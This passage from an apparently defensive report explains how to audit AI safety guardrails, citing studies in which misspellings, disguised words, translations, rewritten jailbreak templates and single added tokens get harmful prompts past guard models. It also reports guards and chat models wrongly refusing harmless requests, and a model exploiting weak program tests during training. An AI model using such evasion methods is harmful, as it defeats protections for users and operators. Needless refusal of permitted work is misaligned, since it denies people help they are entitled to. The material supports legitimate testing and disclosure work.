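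Verified access is also meant to reduce wrongful rejections. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how guardrails increasingly block people who defend computer systems. For example, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026, the cloud-based model it was using refused.

Verification establishes who holds an account but doesn't show what each request is for. An employee can misuse approved access and a thief can steal a login, just as a child can use an adult's verified account. A developer who offers verified access therefore still needs to monitor how people use it. Independent researchers may also find it harder to qualify because they have no employer to vouch for them.

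### When a cheap check is a good first layer

Surface checks are fast and take little computing power. PromptGate's *Keyword Blocklist*, the manual for one word filter, says that comparing a typical message with 100 listed words takes about 10 microseconds. The filter shows which word caused each rejection, which helps administrators find bad entries quickly but also reveals the word to attackers. The manual recommends the filter for secret project names and regulated terms, but not for broad subjects such as politics.

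Surface checks are also predictable, which has a drawback in training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak set of program tests accepts the same wrong program every time, so the error does not average out as random errors do. The researchers trained a small model twice on 250 programming tasks, changing only the tests that determined the reward. Rewards for wrong programs did not grow during training with the weak tests, and the model improved in both runs. A model may therefore exploit a fixed flaw, but it does not always do so. Because the flaw was fixed, the researchers could also find what the weak tests missed with little effort before training, by running sample programs through both those tests and stricter ones.

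A quick check works well as a first layer if its final verdicts are reliable and a better check reviews the rest. Hand-written mathematics checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so Huang and colleagues let their acceptances stand and sent only the rejected answers to a language model. The combination recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the checkers alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct, but training took 25.7% longer.

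Safety filters often do the opposite: a check that uses little compute lets most traffic through and sends anything suspicious to one that uses more. A wrongful flag then takes some extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can make the first stage very sensitive. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant referring about 10% of all traffic. The system used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. Newer models and software account for about a threefold saving, and the two-stage design for the remaining factor of roughly 1.8.

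The final version used a probe as its first stage. It cut computation more than 40-fold compared with the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme had found such a method against the intermediate version either, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools.

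*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a Google system in which a probe makes the final decision when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. One combination of the two made fewer errors than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Another, which used the language model on 8% of prompts, did better than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

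When the first stage's decision to pass is final, its misses limit the whole system:

share of attacks stopped = share flagged by the first stage × share of those stopped by the second

If the first stage is a word list that flags half of all attacks, the system can catch at most half of them, even if the second stage is perfect. A more sensitive threshold can raise that limit for a classifier but not for a word list. Attackers can also look for wording that the first stage misses. The Google researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

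Adding layers also helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of attacks and either one can block a message. If their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still do. The errors of language-model judges appear to overlap heavily. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

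## How to test for the gap before an attacker finds it

Accidents exposed the gaps in AI graders and age checks, but developers and auditors can also look for gaps deliberately. The table lists seven steps, ordered roughly by how much effort they take.

| Step | Access needed | Sign of a gap | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the property and the features that usually accompany it | The guardrail's rules or labelling instructions | The rules describe a feature instead of the property | Features nobody thought of |
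| Count how often feature and property come apart | Training and test data | Almost no exceptions | Features nobody counted |
| Try empty and irrelevant inputs | Verdicts | A verdict that the input cannot justify | Features that matter only within ordinary text |
| Run minimal pairs with control insertions | Verdicts, preferably scores | The suspect feature flips more verdicts than the control | Other features, wordings and positions |
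| Compare the guardrail with a word counter | Labelled training and test data | The word counter does almost as well | Shortcuts that do not involve vocabulary |
| Hold out whole data sources | Data sorted by source, and the means to retrain | Performance drops on the missing source | Attackers who adapt |
| Commission an adaptive search | Verdicts; scores or internal weights allow a stronger search | The searchers succeed within their budget | What a longer or different search would find |

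### Definitions, counts and empty inputs

The tester first writes down what the guardrail has to establish, precisely enough that two people would label the same item the same way. For example, "the user is over 18" is a different property from "the face looks over 18". The tester then lists the features that usually accompany the property, such as words, sentence forms, length, punctuation, position, language and source.

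Public test sets cannot supply the definition of harm. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that each safety benchmark defines harm in its own way, and that some label only the prompt while others label the prompt and answer together. The paper reports a check of cases where the original labels conflicted with the policy being applied. A developer who merges test sets without such a check may mistake a disagreement between labels for an error by the guard.

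For each feature on the list, the tester counts the harmful and harmless items with and without it. The most important counts are of the exceptions, the items whose label differs from the usual one for that feature. When Feng and colleagues counted the rare refusals labelled harmful in the GR-Train data, they included only examples whose written reasoning agreed with the final label. This precaution is sensible because a few wrong labels could otherwise make up most of such a small group. The tester also does the same count on the test data, because a test set without exceptions cannot reveal a shortcut.

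Next, the tester submits inputs that contain no evidence for the property, such as a blank space, a single symbol or random text. A grader should reject them all, and an attack detector should pass them all. This test is quick because the tester knows the right verdict in advance. Li and Liu's scan of single tokens is an example.

### A worked audit with minimal pairs

In an invented example, an auditor suspects that a certain phrase makes a guard more lenient. The auditor takes 300 harmful items that the guard stops and makes two copies of each, one with the phrase added and one with a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place. The guard lets through 24 of the copies with the phrase and 3 of those with the neutral sentence.

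| | Neutral sentence flips the verdict | Neutral sentence does not |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase flips the verdict | 2 | 22 |
| Phrase does not | 1 | 275 |

The flip rates are 8% and 1%. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor looks only at the 23 items on which the two insertions had different effects. If the phrase were no more powerful than the neutral sentence, each of these items would be equally likely to flip for either one, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 1:

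p = 2 × (1 + 23) / 2²³ ≈ 0.000006

All 23 items can fall on the same side in one way, and a single item can differ from the rest in 23 ways. Doubling the total covers splits in either direction. Chance would produce a split this uneven about six times in a million.

The phrase flipped verdicts 7 percentage points more often than the control did, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 10 points. The p-value does not measure the size of this effect.

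An auditor who tries many phrases needs a stricter standard, because one of them may stand out by luck. Young compared ten guards with one another using a version of McNemar's test for larger samples. This required 45 comparisons, so Young divided the usual limit of 0.05 by 45 and accepted only p-values below 0.0011. The invented result would meet this standard. The strongest of many phrases will still tend to look stronger than it is, so the auditor should measure its flip rate again on new items.

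Now suppose the phrase had flipped none of the 300 verdicts. The true flip rate could still be about 1%. If r is the true rate, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is 0.00994. A handy approximation is the rule of three:

upper limit of the 95% range ≈ 3 / number of items = 3 / 300 = 1%

The rule assumes that the items are independent. If the 300 items are 30 requests in ten similar versions each, they may carry little more information than 30 items would, in which case the limit rises to about 10%.

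The auditor should also test in the other direction by adding alarming words and neutral words to harmless items that the guard passes. Where a suspect phrase occurs naturally, the auditor can also remove it. Such edits can make the text unnatural. For its training data, *HaloGuard 1.0* instead used harmless requests set in legitimate contexts such as journalism and medicine, so that each resembled one a user might send.

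### When a low flip rate is a bad sign

A guard that ignores its input never changes its verdict. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found nearly this behavior in AI models that answer questions about medical images. One model had a flip rate (how often its answer changed) of only 1.5%, but the paper classified 98.5% of its cases as dangerous. Across ten combinations of model and data, lower flip rates went with more dangerous cases, and the changes that made models more consistent also made their answers depend less on the image.

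A tester can detect this with pairs that require different verdicts. *GuardianBench* (2026) contains 1,512 pairs for AI models that judge the safety of instructions to robots. Both instructions in a pair refer to the same scene, but one is safe and the other is not. Each pair has one of three outcomes:

- The model gives two correct verdicts.
- It gives two different verdicts, both wrong.
- It gives the same verdict twice.

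A model that approves everything gets half of the instructions right but none of the pairs.

Averages can also hide large changes in individual cases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded a refusal in several ways and recorded Llama Guard 3 8B's safety scores for each version. The original wording averaged 0.999, and a short apology with a refusal averaged 0.981. But for at least one prompt, the two versions' scores differed by 0.96, which would reverse the verdict at almost any threshold.

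### From CheckList to guard models

Researchers developed collections of such tests before guard models existed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea from software engineering, where programmers test what a program does without looking at its code. Their method, CheckList, has the tester list abilities that a language program needs, such as handling negation, and try up to three kinds of test for each:

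- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
- An invariance test changes something irrelevant and expects the same answer.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The last two kinds work on unlabelled text because they compare a program's answers with each other. Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that detect whether a text is favourable. Replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the result in 7% to 21% of cases. All three programs failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

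In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this approach to hate speech filters. They chose the tests by reviewing research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that filters remove posts that quote hate to condemn it, so the researchers included a test for this.

HateCheck has 29 tests, of which 18 cover forms of hate and 11 cover harmless text with similar wording. Five people labelled each of the 3,901 original cases. The researchers removed 173 cases that were ambiguous or came from the same template as an ambiguous one, which left 3,728. They tested two commercial products and two classifiers of their own, which used the language model BERT with different training data. The table shows the share of cases that each filter classified correctly.

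| Filter | All hateful cases | All harmless cases | Negated hate | Reclaimed slurs | Quoting hate to condemn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first data set | 75.5% | 36.0% | 12.8% | 39.5% | 26.6% |
| BERT, second data set | 65.5% | 48.5% | 12.0% | 33.3% | 32.9% |
| Perspective (Google) | 89.5% | 48.2% | 3.8% | 28.4% | 15.6% |
| SiftNinja (Two Hat) | 9.0% | 86.6% | 96.2% | 18.5% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught the most hate but rejected nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. SiftNinja scored 96.2% on the same test, but this doesn't show that it recognizes negation, because it also let through 91% of the hateful cases. All four filters did poorly on slurs that members of a group use about themselves.

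The two BERT classifiers had the same design, but on neutral statements that mention a protected group, one was right 20.6% of the time and the other 58.7%. That difference suggests the training data were at least partly responsible for the errors. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside tests on real posts.

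*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages. Reclaimed slurs are still a problem in English, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate them.

The invariance idea has also grown into a larger field called metamorphic testing. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), researchers collected 191 rules of this kind from earlier work, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that this approach found 11% of failures that ordinary testing had missed. Metamorphic testing also produces false alarms, so a person should check a sample of the failures before anyone tries to fix them.

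Recent tests apply the same idea to AI safety. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares five guards' verdicts on requests with and without documents from a search, which many chatbots add to a user's question. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) generates close paraphrases of 2,000 prompts from public test sets to find harmless requests that a chatbot accepts in one wording and refuses in another.

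### Fifteen models under changed input

*On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports one of the broadest tests of guard models. The researchers tested 13 guard models and a general language model with two different sets of instructions. They used 100 plainly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones, then misspelled or disguised the key words. They also wrote an indirect version of each harmful prompt by hand, because automatic rewriting often changed its meaning. The table shows results for five of the guards, as the number of prompts out of 100.

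| Guard | Harmful missed, unaltered | Harmful missed, misspelled | Harmful missed, disguised words | Harmful missed, indirect wording | Harmless rejected, unaltered | Harmless rejected, misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3 | 44 | 50 | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 20 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 2 |
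| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of all downloads of guard models from Hugging Face in early 2025. It missed 1 unaltered prompt and 20 misspelled ones. The 20 include every prompt that got through with at least one of five kinds of misspelling, as if an attacker had tried them all. Any single kind got 6 to 13 prompts through. (For disguised words, the paper's text gives 30 misses and its table gives 32.)

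If Bassani and Sanchez had tested only harmful prompts, the Granite Guardian models would have seemed almost immune to misspellings. But they also tested harmless prompts, and the 2B model rejected 62 of these when they contained the kind of misspelling that affected it most. It apparently treated misspelling itself as a sign of harm, so it would wrongly reject some harmless requests from people who spell badly.

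A guard that catches all 100 prompts in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 3%. Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating good results as proof of general robustness. They tested only English prompts and no closed commercial guards. A prompt that gets past a guard may still fail, because the chatbot behind it can refuse.

### Other languages

Translating a prompt is another edit that should not change the verdict. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) tested how chat models respond to harmful prompts without separate guards. They collected 1.9 million responses to 315 prompts in ten languages, using 16 models at different settings for a total of 61 configurations.

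A raw rate of unsafe answers mixes up several causes, so Zhang and colleagues separated them with a method from educational testing:

P(safe response) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. In the second, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the remaining difficulty of this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Someone should inspect any translated prompt with a large τ.

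Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, although researchers had expected models to be least safe in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. Sixteen of the 22 were configurations of Grok models, so the 22 results are not independent. Averaged over these 16, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had merely failed to understand the other languages, but found this in only 2.2% of the responses they examined.

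Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for some prompts. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found problems in 11% of 945 translations. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model that answered it did nothing wrong. Testers should have native speakers check translations before counting answers as failures.

Separate guards also perform differently across languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its guard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found lower scores in African languages than in English for every family of guards it tested.

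A guard can miss attacks or wrongly reject harmless requests, and a test with only harmful prompts detects only the first kind of error. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested 17 guards for AI agents and found significant changes in error rates for 39 of 77 combinations of guard and language. The most affected guard changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than in a placebo comparison. None of the guards with 12 billion parameters or more missed significantly more attacks in any language, but several wrongly rejected more harmless requests.

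### Word counters and held-out sources

The next step is to use the guard's training data to train a simple classifier that sees only word counts, then give it and the guard the same test, as Wang and colleagues did with their probes. If the classifier does almost as well as the guard, the tester can look at the guard's results only on the items the classifier gets wrong, or replace harmful content with harmless content in the same sentence and test the guard on the result.

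Holding out each source in turn, as Fomin did, takes more work. The detector is trained on the other sources and tested on the one left out. Across detectors built on four language models, the AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points lower with this method than with a random split that put examples from every source in both the training and test sets.

A separate classifier identified prompts' sources with 96.6% accuracy, so the detectors could have used the source as a shortcut, though this does not prove they did. Collections with only one label cannot fully explain the gap, because it was 12.5 points on five collections that contained both labels.

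The average also obscured complete failures. A detector built on one model caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out collection, while one built on another model caught none.

The tester has to set the threshold before looking at the held-out source, because an operator cannot adjust it for attacks nobody has seen. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) follows this rule and also records how confident a detector was about the attacks it missed. Confident misses are worse than uncertain ones in systems that send only uncertain cases to a person, because no person reviews them.

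Performance can also drop because the new source defines harm differently or contains a different problem. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of injected instructions aimed at agents, with similar rates of wrongful rejection. The model was trained to detect harmful content, so its weakness on injections is unsurprising, but a buyer still needs to know about it.

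A small drop can also mislead. The guard with the smallest drop in Young's comparison had classified little more than half of the public prompts correctly to begin with.

Fomin trained each simple detector in minutes, but retraining a large guard once per source could be impractical. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial guard, so they have to write new test prompts, as Young did. Finding the gap also does not show how to close it. Fomin tried seven known methods for making classifiers work on new sources, and none came close to eliminating the drop in performance.

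### Why fixed tests wear out

A public test becomes less informative once developers train a guard on it, or even use its scores to choose between versions of the guard. The guard may then handle the published examples but fail on other examples of the same problem.

Bassani and Sanchez placed 100 harmful prompts inside a published attack template, a fixed text designed to get requests past a model's safety training. Four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of them. When the researchers rewrote the template but kept its logic, the same models missed 29% to 98%. Three of the four had also rejected at least 92% of harmless requests inside every version of the original template, so they had probably learned to recognise the template itself. The available information about the models' training data was not detailed enough to confirm this.

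Tests for wrongful rejection can also become less useful over time. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent chat models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% in FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts. Some of the improvement on XSTest may be real, but the test no longer distinguishes between these models. It still reveals errors in guard models. A guard introduced in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly rejected 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

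A developer can slow this decay by keeping part of a test private and replacing items regularly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends adding prompts that people or automated searches have recently found. The old items are still useful for checking that an update has not brought back a known flaw.

### Searching adaptively

Even a new test has a fixed list of inputs, whereas an attacker can look at the guardrail's verdict on each attempt and change the next one. In adaptive testing, people or programs do the same for the developer. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defenses.

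Bassani and Sanchez used a program with access to each guard's internal weights to search for tokens that would change the guard's verdict when added to a harmful prompt. A single added token was enough 44.5% of the time on average. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only one of the 100 prompts when they were unaltered, but one added token was enough to change its verdict on 54 of them. With four added tokens, every model missed at least 81% of the prompts. Attackers seldom have access to a commercial guard's weights, but anyone can download the models in this study.

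Before commissioning a search for inputs that the guard misjudges, the developer should define success, set a budget and decide what the searchers may see. Searchers who see only the guard's verdicts have the same access as an ordinary customer, while those who see its scores or weights give a better idea of the worst case. Some searchers should look for harmless inputs that the guard rejects, because fixes often make it reject more of them. The developer should also record every attempt, since three successes in 50 attempts mean something very different from three in 50,000.

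If the searchers find nothing, that result applies only to those people, that budget and that version of the guard. In one version of Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, outside experts using automated tools found weaknesses that the company's paid testers missed. Fixing one weakness can also make a different attack the easiest, so someone has to search again after each major change.

### Which flaws to repair first

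A thorough search may produce more flaws than a developer can repair at once. For graders, Lyu and colleagues ranked flaws by exposure, which combines how often a model produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. A similar calculation works for other guardrails:

extra errors per month = items per month × share with the feature × increase in the error rate

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 harmful and 1,000,000 harmless messages a month, and testing has found three flaws.

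| Flaw | Items affected | Increase in error rate | Extra errors per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase from the worked audit | 2% of harmful messages | 7 points | 14 wrongful acceptances |
| A rare string that a search program found | 0.01% of harmful messages | 90 points | about 1 wrongful acceptance |
| An alarming word with an innocent meaning | 3% of harmless messages | 10 points | 3,000 wrongful rejections |

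The rare string could become common, because attackers can choose to use it. If somebody published it and 5% of harmful messages then contained it, the guard would wrongly accept 450 more messages a month. Current use is a good guide to how much a flaw matters when people run into it by accident, but for flaws that attackers could exploit, the developer should also consider how easily someone could find and copy the method.

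The totals do not reflect severity either. One detailed answer about a weapon may matter more than thousands of refused questions about computer processes, so a developer should rank the two kinds of error separately before deciding how to divide the work.

### Monitoring after release

A log of blocked messages doesn't include the harmful messages that the guard passed, so the operator also has to review passed messages. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate but finds rare errors slowly. If one in 10,000 passed messages is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has only about a 26% chance of containing any. Reviewers will find more if they also look at messages that scored just below the threshold, or that a second guard of a different design would have stopped.

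It also matters which part of the system made each decision. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested Claude Opus 5 on a difficult set of harmless prompts. The provider's filter blocked 17.4% of them and the model refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model would have left most of these rejections in place.

Monitoring can also rely on surface features. In the same study, searching replies for standard refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while an AI judge put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the phrase search undercounted refusals, giving a rate of 7.0% compared with the judge's 11.5%.

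The operator should rerun the minimal pairs after every update to the guard, the chatbot or the software between them. A sudden change in the rejection rate for one language or group of users is a reason to investigate, even if the overall rate stays the same.

### Reporting a flaw privately

Outsiders who find a gap can tell the developer before they publish it, as the researchers who tested DNA screening did. Young notified the organizations that deploy the tested guards before publishing and withheld detailed attack templates. Bassani and Sanchez published error rates but are withholding the test materials until other researchers have largely solved the problems. Withholding materials makes misuse harder but also prevents others from checking the results, so a researcher could offer the materials privately to independent testers.

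A useful report includes the guardrail's version, the test date, and what the guardrail was supposed to protect. It also includes flip rates for both the suspect feature and the control, with enough private examples for the developer to reproduce them. The reporter and the developer can then agree on a publication date. The reporter should withhold some examples for testing the repair, because a developer who has seen every example could pass the retest by blocking only those examples.
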